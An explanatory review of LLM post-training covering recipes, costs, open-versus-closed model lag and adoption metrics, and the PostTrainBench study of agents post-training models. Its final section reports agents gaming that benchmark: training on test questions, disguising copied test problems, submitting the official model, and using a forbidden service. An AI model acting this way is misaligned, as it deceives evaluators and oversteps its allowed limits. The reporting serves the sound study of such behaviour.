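The second forecast describes Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO well, since all three teams fine-tuned a chat model on another model's reasoning. It missed DeepSeek-R1, which came out the same month and used large-scale reinforcement learning, though no open group has since repeated R1's full training.

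In November 2026 Lambert's tone was more worried. His talk at Cornell warned that complete post-training at the leading companies' level was rapidly moving out of reach for everyone else. In a summary of the talk, Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, wrote that post-training had gone from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in just 18 months. He also listed six questions that he considers badly neglected:

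- how to design the software around a model that manages what it reads and remembers
- how to shape a model's character, and how this affects safety and trust
- how to build open training environments in large numbers
- how to control the amount of reasoning a model does
- how to run sound experiments on scaling up reinforcement learning
- how systems of several models improve as they grow

Open work on some of these questions has begun. Maiya and colleagues published a method for character training, Ivison and colleagues built TMax, and Khatri and colleagues fitted scaling curves for reinforcement learning. The scaling work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which suggests that cost is one reason these questions have been neglected.

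Lambert has a stake in these conclusions. He worked on Zephyr, two versions of Tülu, several Olmo models and TMax, and he now runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for post-training that could benefit from the funding he calls for. In January 2025 he called his own claim that post-training was becoming more important "self-serving". His work on these projects also makes him unusually well informed about what open groups can afford.

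### Two histories of the same years

Lambert and Raschka have each reviewed the field year by year. Lambert describes how the typical post-training recipe changed, and Raschka identifies what developers focused on besides larger models and more pretraining.

| Year | Lambert: shape of the recipe | Raschka: main focus |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT's three stages | RLHF with PPO |
| 2023 | The same three stages | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
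| 2024 | More stages, including RLVR | Mid-training |
| 2025 | Large-scale reinforcement learning at the center | RLVR with GRPO |
| 2026 | Many specialist models merged into one | Forecast: wider use of RLVR, and more computing per answer |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Raschka chose it for 2023 because many people were using it to make small custom models. His choice for 2024, mid-training, refers to specialized stages between general pretraining and post-training, so it is outside Lambert's subject.

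At the end of 2025, Raschka predicted that RLVR would spread beyond math and code in 2026, and developers have since used such rewards for web search and customer service. He also expected more training in which a second language model scores the explanation as well as the final answer. DeepSeek had tried scoring intermediate steps for R1 and found that the benefit did not justify the extra computing. TMax, an open project from 2026, still rewards only the finished result. Raschka did not predict the merging of specialists, which Lambert considers the main change of the year.

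For 2027, Raschka predicts progress in continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without retraining it from scratch. He says he does not know why people discussed it so much in 2025, since there had been no breakthrough. Models still forget some of what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new.

His review also reports that after he added several published fixes to GRPO, including some from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, bad updates no longer ruined his training runs and he no longer had to go back to earlier saved versions. This is one person's experience on a small scale, but he had no method of his own to promote.

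### What post-training costs

In January 2025 Lambert made rough estimates of the full cost of post-training several models. He based them mainly on staff and data costs, and added the cost of computing.

| Model | Released | Estimated cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Early 2023 | Well under $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2 | Mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, RLHF and safety work |
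| Llama 3.1 | Mid-2024 | Over $50 million | A team of about 200, similar preference data, larger models |
| Tülu 3 | Late 2024 | Over $1 million | A large academic project that bought no human data |

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 counts only GPU time, while Lambert's estimates are guesses that cover many more expenses, so the DeepSeek figure doesn't necessarily contradict this trend.

Computing has since become a larger share of the cost of post-training. Lambert estimated that post-training could already account for 40% or more of the total compute behind a model like o1. In a 2026 talk, he gave several reasons for the growth, including long rollouts, which fill the GPUs' memory, and the use of language models to grade the results. Safety checks also add to the compute. In August 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring its models' written reasoning took about 20% as much compute as generating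 the monitored text.

Open groups can still afford single stages of post-training. The sandboxes and GPUs for one TMax run cost less than $10,000 at ordinary rental prices. The nine days of post-training for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model cost about $440,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A well-funded institute can pay that, but few university groups can. Lambert's warning is therefore more convincing for complete recipes than for research on one part at a time.

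### How many months behind

Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models concern open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between the closed model's release and the day the open model's weights became public.

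| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag today differs from the lag at release because it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3, it was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, but was 93 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

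Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index of cybersecurity skills from the research group Epoch AI. The top-scoring open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, did about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models may be weaker in cybersecurity than in general, but timing probably matters too, since the comparison dates from October 2026, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

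Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from the evaluator METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fitted trends, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}$, or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. Open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if both trends continued. Epoch AI's general index gives an average lag of about four months.

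All these figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because old tests no longer separate the best models and new ones may be too hard for earlier models to score on at all. Raschka chose the Progress Index partly because the tests in Artificial Analysis' main index change from version to version.

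The lag in days is also a poor measure of what people can do with a model. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3's lag was only about a month shorter than R1's. A three-month lag can matter a great deal when closed models have just become useful for a new kind of work, and very little at other times.

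The true lag could also be longer or shorter than these estimates. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger models in private before they released them, which would make the lag longer. It would also be longer if open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public benchmarks. In his 2025 review, Raschka called this habit "benchmaxxing" and advised treating a good score as a minimum requirement, because it does not prove that one model is better than another. The lag could be shorter if a company waits weeks after finishing a model to publish its weights, because the delay makes its methods look further behind than they are.

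**Fully open models** are much further behind. Marin, which released its Snowball model with its data and code, estimates that it trails open-weight models by nine to fifteen months. Snowball's test results fit the upper part of that range, since it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, released 14 months earlier. Adding Raschka's three months would put Marin roughly 12 to 18 months behind the best closed models. This is only a rough estimate, because the two lags come from different tests and Snowball is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

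### Openness and adoption

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same distinction between open weights and full openness. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release model weights, while the Allen Institute, Hugging Face, Marin and the research group EleutherAI also release training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two groups because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all.

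Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases against the definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software. None came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. The count shows how little developers disclose about the best-known open models, but it does not measure the quality of fully open ones.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the major developers, open and closed, out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from the new questions and companies added to the index that year. A company can earn points by describing its data without releasing it, so a high score does not mean that outsiders can repeat the training. The State of AI Report and Stanford's AI Index are broader annual surveys of research, business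 and policy, and post-training is a small part of each.

The ATOM Report, which Lambert writes with a colleague, measures how many people adopt open models. Interconnects' *What I've been building* (2026) explains its main number, the Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model's downloads with those of other models of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is on course to become one of the ten most downloaded ever in its size class. The adjustment for size matters because people download small models far more often than large ones.

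Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, or a researcher's test program can download it again every day. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March 2026. The ATOM Report therefore also tracks the market for hosted models. The report grew out of a campaign for American investment in open models, which Lambert describes as "arguably a manifesto", and its figures support that cause.

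### AI agents that do the post-training

In his November talk, Lambert also considers which of his own projects AI could almost have done by itself. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can post-train a model on their own. They gave agents a base model, a benchmark and 10 hours on one H100 GPU, and told them to raise the model's score as far as they could. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the grading program or submit a different model. Another language model checked each run for cheating, and flagged runs received the base model's original score.

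Each agent worked on 28 combinations, pairing each of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a Gemma model to write short programs. It collected about 203,000 examples, but training was too slow and timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

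The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The table lists its results alongside two baselines, the base model alone and the base model with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Base model | With worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
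| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

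The agent tripled the base models' average, but most of that gain was possible without training. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt correct this. The models Opus 4.6 trained beat the prompted base models by 5.1 points on average, but the whole lead came from function calling, and they did no better on the other six tests combined.

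Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model that scored 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google built its version for general use, and the agent only had to prepare its model for this test.

The agents relied almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only the Claude agents used GRPO, always after a first round of SFT, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. One agent tried DPO once, and none used PPO. This may have been sensible with a single GPU and 10 hours, so the results do not show whether the agents could have run a longer training recipe.

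Some agents cheated. Checks of the newer agents raised 23 flags for training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted the official model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's service, but did so about five hours later. Rank and colleagues think that the rule was no longer in its working memory by then.

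Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The judge may also have missed some cases and flagged others wrongly.

These scores date from early 2026, and better agents are now available. Scores had already been rising quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later. The agent program used to run the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own program and 7.7% with an open-source one.

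PostTrainBench rewards agents for applying known methods well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a harder test, in which agents have to invent a training method. The standard for comparison was a technique, from a recent paper the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In October 2026 the best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. These early results cover only one human invention, so they are weak evidence of how agents would do on others.
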